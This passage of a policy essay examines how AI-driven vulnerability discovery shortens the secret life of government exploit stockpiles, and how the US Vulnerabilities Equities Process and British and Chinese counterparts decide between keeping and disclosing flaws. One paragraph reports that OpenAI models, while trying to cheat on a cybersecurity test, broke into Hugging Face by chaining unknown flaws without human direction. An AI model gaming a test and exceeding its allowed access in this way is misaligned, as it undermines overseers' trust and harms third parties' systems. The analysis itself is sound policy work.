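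The figures for Chrome and Firefox were about three points higher in an earlier version of the study. Some of the Chrome duplicates had come from Google's own automated testing, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice, so Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and removed those duplicates.

The published rates count only rediscoveries made between the first report to the maker and the release of the patch. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, and only 10 of Chrome's 195 came after more than six months. After the first few months, the maker has usually fixed the flaw and nobody gains much by reporting it, so the drop in rediscoveries doesn't show that a flaw is safe once it has survived that long. A flaw in a secret stockpile has no patch coming, so other people can go on finding it. The published rates are therefore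 probably too low for a flaw that stays secret and unpatched for a full year.

Record-keeping errors also lower the rates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Other errors raise the rates, because bounty hunters sometimes submit one flaw under several names.

Much of the gap between the two 2017 studies comes from the flaws they looked at. BUSBY picked flaws that were useful for attacks, while people report all sorts of flaws to software makers, including some that no one could exploit. More people also seem to find the easier flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those at the next level of severity.

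Many publicly known flaws were found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of junk input until it crashes. Ablon and Bogart suggest that developers of private exploits may find different flaws because they read the code by hand.

In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive named Brown at the exploit seller Exodus gave a much shorter average shelf life for its products, about one year. The few flaws BUSBY bought lasted 1.4 years on average, closer to that estimate than the flaws it found itself. Whoever sold them may have offered them to other buyers too, or they may have been easier to find.

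The table converts these figures into persistence. Where a source gives an average lifetime, the conversion assumes a constant risk.

| Basis of the estimate | What ends the secret | Yearly chance of loss | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median yearly share | Public disclosure | 6% | 0.94 |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | Public disclosure | 13% | 0.87 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | A second report before the patch | 11% | 0.89 |
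| Herr and colleagues, Android | A second report before the patch | 22% | 0.78 |
| Lohn, Firefox C++ lines | An edit to the flawed line | 20% | 0.80 |
| Brown in Motherboard, average life of one year | Any cause | 63% | 0.37 |

A secret flaw lasts only if nobody discloses it and no edit to the code removes it. If the two risks are independent, a well-hidden browser flaw with a 0.87 chance of escaping disclosure and a 0.80 chance of escaping an edit has a persistence of about 0.7. This figure is rough because it combines data from different software, but it is well below 0.94. In the die example, the difference would lower the use threshold from 3 to 2.

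### When searchers start to meet

Before AI, flaws stayed secret for a fairly long time because skilled people were scarce and there was far more code than they could read. Two teams could spend a year on the same product and rarely find the same flaw.

Suppose a product contains 1,000 usable flaws and an intelligence service has found 20 of them. If the maker's testers find 20 at random, they can expect to hit 0.4 of the service's flaws, or 2% of its stockpile. If they find 800, they can expect to hit 16, or 80%. On average, the share of the stockpile that the service loses equals the share of all the flaws that the testers find, however many the service holds. A stockpile is therefore fairly safe while each side searches only a small part of the code, but the service loses most of it once defenders find most of the flaws.

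People don't search for flaws at random, so a careful holder could once choose flaws that others were less likely to find. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit developers concentrate on the most complicated parts of a program, which one researcher called "the most annoying", because fuzzing and bounty hunters were less likely to reach them. Tedious code now offers less protection because boredom doesn't limit a language model's search. Two teams that run the same model on the same code will also probably find many of the same flaws, even if neither knows about the other.

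Exploits also tend to be lost in clusters. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone publishes a flaw in one component of a program, others rush to search the same component. A service with five exploits for that component could lose several after a single disclosure. With AI, the program's maker can search the whole program for similar mistakes as soon as the first report arrives.

### What the models have found

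Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of candidate vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and browsers. Some were in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in the video software FFmpeg, where they had gone unnoticed for a long time and survived code turnover.

The Firefox results are more informative because Mozilla, which maintains the browser, confirmed them. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found earlier as high severity, according to Pesoli and colleagues. It then credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high. Herr and colleagues had only 472 high or critical flaws to study from five years of Firefox's main long-term releases. The two datasets use different criteria, but a secret flaw in Firefox was clearly much more likely to be found in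 the spring of 2026 than in any ordinary year before.

The increase extends well beyond one browser. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 large software organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Linux. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the monthly record was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July.

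Epoch warns that some of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for bugs, and that organisations revise severity ratings after publication. The reason for the extra searching hardly matters to someone holding a secret flaw. But a CVE count doesn't show how many of the flaws published by makers were already known to an intelligence service.

As an illustration, suppose a stockpiled flaw's yearly risk of disclosure grew in proportion to the count. If that risk were five times the one implied by the 6.9-year average lifetime, persistence would fall from 0.87 to 0.48, and the average flaw would last about 17 months. The true effect could well be smaller, because July's total may include a backlog of easy flaws that nobody had looked for before, and a good intelligence service may hold few of those. The effect could also grow as the models improve.

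### How soon other models catch up

If only one company had such a model and shared it with a few defenders, a holder could at least work out which products were in danger. That situation didn't last long. In late July 2026, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI notes that the models chained at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, with no human directing them.

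The incident was not a side-by-side comparison, and OpenAI's models may have had the ability for some time before it came to light. Epoch points out that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested they did. So four months is more like an upper limit on how long a second company took to reach this kind of work.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading ones. The developer of a restricted model can choose its users and watch for misuse, but *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that such monitoring will become less effective as people run powerful models on their own machines. A third country's intelligence service could then search the same code for flaws without anyone else knowing. This lag is also short compared with the lifetimes of secret flaws, which used to run to several years. A service that saves an exploit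 for a possible war in three years has to expect that by then many others will have tools at least as good as today's best.

### Found, fixed and installed

After someone finds a flaw, an exploit that uses it still works until the maker fixes the flaw and the target installs the fix. AI has not sped up finding, fixing and installing equally.

Pesoli and colleagues break the cost of the work into five parts: generating candidate reports, validating them, establishing that a flaw has real impact, preparing a fix, and reviewing and shipping it. The cost of one confirmed flaw is

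(cost of generating + cost of validating) ÷ (number of candidates × share that are real)

The cost of a confirmed flaw depends far more on the model's accuracy than on the price of running it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate reports at $10 each, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours checking each one. If 200 are real, which is about the success rate of Opus 4.6 on Firefox, each confirmed flaw costs $1,050. That would fall only to $1,000 if the model were free, but to about $260 if 800 of the reports were real.

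But the 800 real flaws still need fixing. If each takes ten hours of programming and review, the total is 8,000 hours, or about a year's work for four people. Pesoli and colleagues expect fixing flaws to be the new bottleneck, above all in open-source projects, where reports can arrive as fast as machines can produce them but the number of maintainers stays the same. Mozilla coped because it had built a system that removes duplicate reports, tests patches and feeds them into the next release, but a volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings has no such system.

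Then customers have to install the update. Rob Joyce, the top cyber adviser in President Trump's first term, objected to the idea that AI scanning would fix everything in time. "We suck at patching," he said, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

These delays keep stockpiled exploits useful for longer. But the holder can't see which fixes the maker has queued, so it may keep treating an exploit as a long-term asset after a fix has been written. Releasing the fix also carries a risk. In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) argue that AI analysis turns every patch into a public disclosure of the flaw it fixes.

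### Whether the flaws could run out

Police and intelligence agencies hack phones partly because encryption stops them from listening in. Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography, argues that AI could leave governments short of flaws to exploit, because technology companies could use it to search their own products continuously and fix what they find before anyone builds an exploit (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*).

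The security researcher Hamid Kashfi replies that most of the flaws people find with AI go unreported. There is certainly a gap between discovery and disclosure. Epoch AI notes that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, alone claims to have found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws, and that public counts leave out undisclosed flaws. Many undisclosed flaws may only be waiting for a fix. But if attackers are keeping the flaws they find secret, those flaws stay open and older exploits for them keep working.

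ThreatCluster's *AI Threatens Government Hacking Capabilities Amid Vulnerability Decline* (2026) reports that Luna Tong, another researcher, sees a "gold rush" of flaw discovery now and a scarcity of flaws later. That could reconcile much of what Green and Kashfi say, if the flaws people are now finding in secret eventually get fixed too.

The debate over how many undiscovered flaws software contains predates AI. Dan Geer thought flaws were scarce enough that a buyer could corner the world market in them, while Bruce Schneier called them plentiful but unevenly spread. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further and argues that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. Aitel and Geer explain that the number matters because removing one flaw is real progress if there are six, but not if there are 6,000. They wrote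 in 2025 that AI could not yet judge whether a flaw was exploitable. Within a year, Mythos Preview was turning flaws into working exploits, but how many flaws remain is still an open question.

AI also writes new code, which makes its overall effect on flaws harder to predict. Aitel and Geer report that AI was writing a quarter of Google's new code by the end of 2024, and they did not know whether that code contained more or fewer flaws than human code. If AI leads to much more software, it may add flaws as well as remove them.

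Suppose programmers add 200 usable flaws a year to a product and defenders remove 10% of the existing flaws each year. The total settles at 2,000, where additions and removals balance, and a flaw lasts ten years on average. If AI raises the removal rate to 50%, the total falls to 400 and the average life to two years. If AI also doubles the number of new flaws each year, the total settles at 800, but the average life is still two years.

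Stockpiles could therefore lose their value much faster even if Green is wrong about scarcity. The number of flaws left matters to a service looking for a new exploit, but how long it can save one it already has depends on how quickly defenders remove flaws. They almost certainly do this faster than before in well-maintained software.

### The most and least exposed secrets

Flaws in open-source programs are probably the most exposed, because anyone can download the code and run a model on it, and the most exposed of these are probably familiar kinds such as memory errors and unchecked input. This would be a change, since Ablon and Bogart found that flaws lasted almost as long on average in open code (6.5 years) as in closed code (6.9 years), and that no type of flaw or platform lasted significantly longer than the others. Their sample was small, so they may have missed real differences.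 But published source code is also much more useful to a model that can keep reading it than it was to a few people with little time.

Closed source code protects a secret flaw less than the name suggests, because the maker can still read the code, and the maker's own search is the one most likely to end in a patch. A flaw is safer to hold if the product's maker doesn't search for flaws, can't deliver updates or has gone out of business. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in abandoned software "immortal", since nobody is left to fix them. Flaws in many industrial and household devices are nearly as safe for an attacker to hold.

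The lifetime of exploits that chain several flaws together is harder to predict. A rival is unlikely to rediscover a whole chain, even though the Hugging Face incident shows that AI models can build one. But fixing one flaw can disable the whole chain, unless the holder has another to replace it. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the group that included exploits with several flaws lasted only 3.9 years on average, though with so few examples the true average could be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.4. AI discovery may therefore shorten the life of long chains more than that of simple exploits, at least where every flaw in the chain is in well-maintained software.

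None of this measures how many flaws in a particular state's stockpile a rival also holds. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's collection with an adversary's but could not get the data. They used public discoveries instead, a substitution they admit rests on a weak assumption. A little evidence came from a leak of US National Security Agency (NSA) hacking tools, published by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Someone else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws among them. Herr and colleagues mention the resulting 20% but advise against trusting it, since nobody knows how typical those five flaws were.

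The original abstract of their study, from July 2017, suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to one-third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped the calculation in the October revision because no public research had established how government-held flaws differ from others.

A government can learn more about its own stockpile than any outsider can. It can compare its list with each month's new CVEs and run current models on the same products to see whether they find the flaws it is keeping. If a widely available model finds one, that flaw probably won't stay secret much longer. A new model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, so the test has to be repeated with each release.

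## How governments decide to keep or disclose a flaw

Unlike a criminal group, which only has to decide when to use a secret flaw, a government also has hospitals, power stations and ministries that run the flawed software, and it can protect them by telling the maker. An equities process is a government's procedure for deciding whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. "Equity" is Washington's word for an agency's stake in a decision. The best-documented example is the United States' Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

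### A flaw goes before the board

In 2010 the US government wrote the first version of its procedure for deciding whether to keep or disclose a flaw, and it kept the procedure's existence classified for four years. It became public in 2014, according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and revealed that the government had a formal procedure weighted towards disclosure. Agencies had not really been following it. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that its reviews weren't reaching the National Security Council.

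The US government's current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (November 2017), applies when the government learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. Agencies are supposed to disclose such flaws unless they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them. Badly configured devices and products designed without any security do not count as flaws.

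Suppose an NSA engineer had found the login error in the gateway that 50,000 organisations own. The NSA would send a description to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommend keeping or disclosing the flaw. The secretariat would have one business day to notify the other agencies, and they would have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: Defense (which includes the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, ODNI, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office. Homeland Security might point out that American hospitals use the gateway, and the CIA might reply that a ministry it is watching also uses the gateway. If the members can't agree, they vote.

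If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the NSA has seven business days to tell the maker. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the case every year until it discloses the flaw or somebody else makes it public. When the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the members have one business day to reconsider.

The charter also lists options between full disclosure and keeping the flaw secret. The government can tell hospitals how to protect the gateway without saying what is wrong with it, or warn allied governments in secret. It can limit what its own agencies do with the flaw. It can also tell the maker about the flaw by "indirect means", a phrase the charter does not explain.

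The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, and whether customers would install a fix. It weighs these against how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether agencies could get the same result another way. It also considers relations with industry and foreign partners. The charter assigns no weights to these factors. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from a flaw, because it can't tell how many other companies have built the faulty code into medical devices or cash machines.

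Some flaws never reach the board. Zetter reports that agencies need not submit flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. A seller asks for a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that several parties are especially likely to hold, and these most need review. The US government's first *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*, released in 2015, expressly covered flaws that companies and allies had reported, so a flaw was not exempt merely because someone outside the government had found it.

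### Thirty-nine disclosures

US law requires ODNI to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they disclosed and how many they excluded. An unclassified appendix must state how many flaws agencies disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. Since 2022, the law has also required ODNI to publish the appendix.

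The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which is less than a page long, reports 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The number patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. When Zetter wrote about the appendix in early 2025, ODNI had not released one for any other year.

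The figure doesn't show how many flaws the board kept. Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of that year's new cases, the board kept about three. At that rate, it would have taken more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws, all of which were disclosed in one year. That could have happened, but the board may also have kept a larger share in the past.

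Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it counts a flaw as disclosed no matter how long the delay. The Japan Times (2015) reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them. The figure also gives a minor flaw the same weight as one that gives access to every Windows computer, and it excludes flaws that agencies bought under a non-disclosure agreement.

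The best-known outside estimate of the NSA's stockpile of flaws comes from Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University. In a talk at the Defcon hacker conference, reported by Fortune (2016), he used interviews, public documents and budget data to estimate with "moderate" confidence that the agency held dozens. Most of the audience had guessed hundreds. If Healey was right, the stockpile is small enough for officials to discuss every flaw in it, which is how the process was meant to work.

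The NSA does sometimes disclose valuable flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about CVE-2020-0601, a severe flaw in Windows. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* notes that people praised the agency for shifting from offence to defence, but expresses doubt about that shift. One disclosure that the NSA chose to publicise isn't much evidence of how it handles flaws the public never hears about.

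### What happened to EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It worked without a password or any mistake by the victim, so an attacker could build it into a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years.

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Washington evaluates software vulnerabilities*, the first batch revealed unpatched flaws in Cisco and Fortinet equipment that the NSA had apparently kept from both companies. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, took the leak as proof that official assurances about disclosure deserved little trust.

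The NSA then reportedly warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to encrypt files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demand payment for their release. The worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the US and British governments attributed it to North Korea. In late June, Russian military intelligence spread the NotPetya malware, which was built to destroy data, through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. US officials put the damage at about $10 billion.

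WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch came out, so its victims were people who had not installed it. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, which worked on patched machines too, so EternalBlue doesn't account for all of its $10 billion in damage. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, far fewer machines would still have been vulnerable in 2017. In *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Gaudion (2021) blames the government's decision to keep the flaw and says that the VEP governed it. It is doubtful that the VEP governed the original decision. If the NSA had been using EternalBlue since about 2012, it probably first decided to keep the flaw when, by Daniel's account, the wider process wasn't working.

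A leak can give away more than a rediscovery. Someone who rediscovers a flaw still has to build an exploit, and may use it quietly on a few targets, whereas the Shadow Brokers gave everyone on the internet a finished tool at once. One theft can also expose a whole stockpile. If a service has 50 exploits and a 2% chance each year of a leak that exposes them all, it loses an average of one exploit a year, but it loses none in most years and all 50 in a year with a leak.

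A government may lose control of a tool by using it, as well as through theft. The security firm Symantec found that a Chinese espionage group had been using a version of another NSA tool since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tool from an attack the group had observed. Using a secret can therefore give the target the weapon, in addition to reducing what the die model calls its stealth.

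### A rule for one year

A simple rule makes the board's choice easier to examine. Let B be the benefit of keeping a flaw for one more year and H the harm to the country if somebody else attacks through it. Let c be the chance that an adversary rediscovers the flaw during the year, and l the chance that it leaks. The government should keep the flaw if

B > (c + l)H

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose B is 10, H is 100 and l is 2%. The starting value for c is 5.7%, the rate at which outsiders publicly disclosed flaws in the BUSBY collection, although public disclosure isn't quite the same as discovery by an adversary.

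| Chance of rediscovery c | Expected harm (c + l)H | Better choice when B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 7.7 | Keep |
| 8% | 10 | Either |
| 13% | 15 | Disclose |
| 30% | 32 | Disclose |

The answer changes from keeping the flaw to disclosing it at a yearly risk of 8%, so AI could change the decision without making rediscovery very likely. The third row uses the yearly risk implied by the BUSBY flaws' average life of 6.9 years, which is a better estimate than 5.7% and has nothing to do with AI. Even in 2017, a board that relied on 5.7% would have kept this flaw when it should have disclosed it.

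Using a single H also assumes that a leak does the same harm as a rediscovery. A leak could do more, because it gives criminals everywhere a working tool. If it did five times the damage, the expected harm in the top row would be 5.7 + 10, or 15.7, and disclosure would be the better choice there too. EternalBlue suggests that some adjustment of this kind is right. The decision also depends on whose harm counts. Much of the worst damage from EternalBlue fell on Ukraine, British hospitals and companies outside the United States, and a government that counts only harm at home will keep more flaws.

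An agency can easily exaggerate B by counting everything the flaw could provide. B should include only what the country would lose by disclosing, which is the difference between having the flaw and doing without it. In the die example, an even chance of finding a new secret each year reduced the loss from losing the old one by almost half. The same reduction here would bring B down to about 5, and the government should then disclose even when c is 5.7%. An intelligence service that can use AI to find replacement flaws quickly has a weaker case for keeping any one of them.

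### If defenders will find it anyway

Suppose now that defenders also have good AI models. Let d be the chance that they find and fix the flaw before either side benefits from it that year. The expected benefit of keeping it falls to (1 − d)B, and the expected harm falls to (1 − d)(c + l)H. Both shrink by the same factor, so the decision stays the same but matters less.

With c at 30%, disclosure is better by 22 if defenders aren't looking for the flaw. If d is 80%, the benefit of keeping the flaw is 2 and the expected harm is 6.4, so disclosure is better by only 4.4. Suppose disclosure also has drawbacks worth 5, because it takes officials' time and might reveal how the agency found the flaw. The government would then do better to leave the flaw for defenders to find.

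The benefit and the expected harm may not shrink equally. The intelligence service already has its exploit and can use it in January, while a rival that hasn't found the flaw may not be ready until autumn. If the service can get 7 of its 10 units of benefit before the fix arrives, and the expected harm is still 6.4, keeping the flaw is again slightly better than disclosing it. Keeping it here means using it at once, because it will soon be worthless.

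A service could also hold the flaw for less than a year. At 32 a year, holding it for one month has an expected harm of about 2.7. A service that could gain 4 in that month might reasonably use the flaw and then report it, which is what officials described to The Japan Times. This may not protect the public if the target notices, because the target could then learn about the flaw before the maker does.

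The rule also assumes that disclosure prevents the harm, but that is true only if customers install the patch. For a factory controller that hardly anyone updates, disclosure might prevent a fifth of the expected 32, or 6.4, which is less than B. Disclosure would also show attackers where to look. Privately warning the factories that matter most could do more good, and the charter allows it.

AI gives a government more reason to disclose flaws that rivals are likely to find but defenders are not. There may be few such flaws, because rivals and defenders can run similar models. A rival might still find a flaw first if it searches products that their makers neglect, or if the makers have more reports than they can handle.

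### The agencies' case for keeping flaws

Daniel argued for keeping some flaws secret in a White House statement after Heartbleed, quoted in eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?*. He said that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that would stop a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property, or missing more dangerous flaws that other attackers are already using. Agencies find some of those flaws by breaking into the attackers' own systems, so on this argument, keeping one flaw secret can lead to the repair of a worse one.

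Daniel defended retention "for a limited time". The long lifetimes of flaws in the BUSBY collection supported holding them for longer, because if rivals seldom find the same flaws (a low c), disclosure gives up intelligence and protects few people. That argument was reasonable when a typical flaw lasted five years, but because it depends on a low c, it is much weaker for a browser that current models have searched thoroughly. It still holds up well for an obscure product that only a foreign army uses, since few people are searching the code and the flaw could do little harm at home.

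Critics of the process mostly accept that some flaws are worth keeping, but object that outsiders can't check which ones. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public doesn't know how often agencies with offensive missions outvote those with defensive ones, or how many decisions come from appeals. Moussouris notes that each time the board reconsidered the ten older flaws, it had presumably concluded that the risk hadn't risen enough to stop using them. The appendix doesn't say what changed in 2023. If rivals had started to exploit those flaws, that would be some of the best available evidence about c.

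### Thousands of finds and one board

Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects within six weeks. A board that spent half an hour on each would need more than five years of full-time meetings. The process produced 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023.

Most of those 23,000 flaws will never come before the board, because the people who found them intend to tell the makers. The board's workload will depend on how many flaws the government finds with its own tools, which could be many. In spring 2026, the NSA, the agency with the strongest interest in keeping flaws secret, had better means of finding them than CISA, the agency that helps civilian networks defend themselves. The NSA had access to Mythos Preview and CISA did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*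 (2026).

The charter's definition doesn't exempt flaws found by machines. If an NSA analyst runs a model on a browser and confirms a new flaw, the government has learned of a flaw that isn't publicly known, and the NSA should submit it. Other cases are less clear. If a model produces 5,000 candidate reports and people have checked 200, the agency could say that it doesn't yet know of any real flaws among the other 4,800, although it could check them at any time. An AI agent might also discover a flaw during an operation, use it and move on before anyone has described it to the secretariat.

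The exemption for non-disclosure agreements may be another gap. If a contractor kept selling the government AI-found flaws under such an agreement, all of them might bypass the board. Executive Order 14409, on government testing of AI models' hacking abilities, does not settle the matter because, as disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) points out, it sets out no route for disclosing what the models find.

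Officials could handle many more flaws if they stopped treating each as a separate case. They could routinely test the stockpile against widely available models and automatically disclose whatever the models found, leaving the board to discuss only the rest. Testing would be cheap and would give the board evidence about c that it has mostly lacked. The present annual review would be too infrequent, though, because new models come out more than once a year.

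Repairs already lag so far behind discovery that sending makers thousands of extra reports would not protect anyone by itself. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, calls for governments, makers and operators to coordinate large-scale patching, and for sustained investment in automated repair (article abstract in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). A government would do more for the public by disclosing a flaw together with a tested fix than by sending only a report.

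### Proposals to change the process

In *After the Flood: Moving Beyond the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires the United States to change how it retains flaws for offensive operations. They note that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them, and that the government needed a way to decide which ones to disclose. Their argument is notable because Daniel publicly defended the Vulnerabilities Equities Process from the White House, and Healey's research had suggested that the stockpile was smaller than critics feared.

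Two months earlier, Healey (2026) predicted in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that AI would bring back the kind of incident that was common around 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm spread so widely that the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week. If he is right, the harm H from any flaw in common software is rising along with c, which strengthens the case for disclosing such flaws more than a change in c alone would.

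Older proposals dealt mainly with who decides and who checks the decisions. Gaudion wanted the president to put the process into an executive order, because it was only an agreement among agencies. She opposed writing it into law because she thought fixed rules would become outdated as technology changed. Only the reporting duty is now law, so an administration can change the rest if it tells the intelligence committees. Healey told Zetter he could imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them. An executive order wouldn't prevent that for long, since a later president can revoke it.

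Gaudion would also move the secretariat from the NSA to CISA, to reduce companies' suspicion that the process favours spying. That is sensible only if CISA has the tools to judge the flaws, including access to the strongest models. Otherwise it would depend on the NSA to tell it how easily others could find the flaws. She also proposes giving industry a voice. Makers know best how long a fix would take, but a maker that hears about a flaw during the discussion can fix it whatever the board decides.

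Her ideas on reporting would be easier to carry out. Congress would learn how many flaws agencies had kept, for how long and why, and how many they had bought and at what price. She cites an estimate that the NSA had $25.1 million for buying zero-days in 2013. An inspector general would audit the decisions each year. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) likewise uses WannaCry and NotPetya to show how the government's interests conflict. An audit could compare past estimates of c with what happened to the flaws. Without that comparison, the board can't tell that its estimates are out of date.

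According to OODA Loop, a Council on Foreign Relations task force recommended expanding the process internationally. Decisions would then take into account some of the harm to other countries. Gaudion expected the United States to come under pressure as allies published their own procedures. Britain did so in 2018 and Australia in 2019.

### Britain's process and China's reporting rule

In Britain, GCHQ runs the procedure. The agency intercepts communications and also defends British networks through its National Cyber Security Centre. The procedure starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts reviews each flaw first, and harder cases go to a board and then to a committee under the centre's chief executive. The most serious disputes can reach the foreign secretary. Officials review retained flaws at least once a year, and a judicial commissioner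 oversees the process.

A defensive official therefore has more say in Britain than in the United States, where the board votes and the NSA runs the secretariat. But the British process involves fewer departments, and both the attackers and the defenders work for GCHQ. It also exempts flaws in products that the maker no longer supports, because there is nobody to fix them. That is reasonable for patching, but people who still use the product might want to know that they should replace it. Britain also reviews flaws case by case, so it faces the same question about volume.

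China's 2021 rule covers flaws discovered by people outside the government. Since September of that year, companies that make software or network equipment in China have had to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless the authorities agree, and they may not share an undisclosed flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker. In late November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw to the American foundation that maintains the affected software. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

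The rule has a defensive purpose, since a ministry that learns of flaws early can warn the operators of important networks. But researchers at the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the ministry shared reports with bodies including a centre run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. China has published no procedure for deciding whether its spies may use the reported flaws. A large collection of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing. Critics have raised this concern about Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for AI-found flaws (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

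Flaws that reach the Chinese state in this way are poorly suited to stockpiling, because the maker already knows about them and is probably working on a patch. An intelligence service that wants to exploit one should do so immediately. As Chinese companies use AI to search their own products for flaws, the state will probably receive many more of them. Each will stay usable for longer if the companies can't write patches as fast as their models find flaws.

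## When rivals fear losing their advantages to each other

In the timing models, the target does nothing while the holder waits for a good moment. Suppose that two neighbouring states each have an exploit that can shut down the other's air-defence radar, and each suspects that the other has one too. Each must now estimate both how long its secret will last and what its rival will do. A state that would otherwise have kept its exploit for years may use it immediately if it expects an imminent attack.

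### Fear of the other side's fear

If an armed householder meets an armed burglar on the stairs, both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up in the same position with nuclear weapons. He described a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows as each side takes account of what the other fears.

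Glenn Kent and David Thaler later turned this worry into a way of judging nuclear forces. Their RAND report, *First-Strike Stability*, defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower believes the other has a motive to strike first. Because the definition is about beliefs, a crisis can be unstable even if neither side wants to attack.

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, concluded that cutting American and Soviet forces could make a first strike more tempting, because the types of weapons and where each side kept them mattered more than the totals. For example, a first strike could target a hundred missiles in known silos, but ten on a hidden submarine could still be used to retaliate.

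Defences can also increase the incentive to strike first. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) found that nationwide missile defences would generally erode stability when they competed with the other side's offensive forces. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so it would help the side that fired first.

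The equivalent test for secret exploits is what each side could still do after the other had used its best exploits. A state with 50 exploits and one fragile command network may be more nervous than one with five exploits and several independent networks.

### Three reasons to strike first

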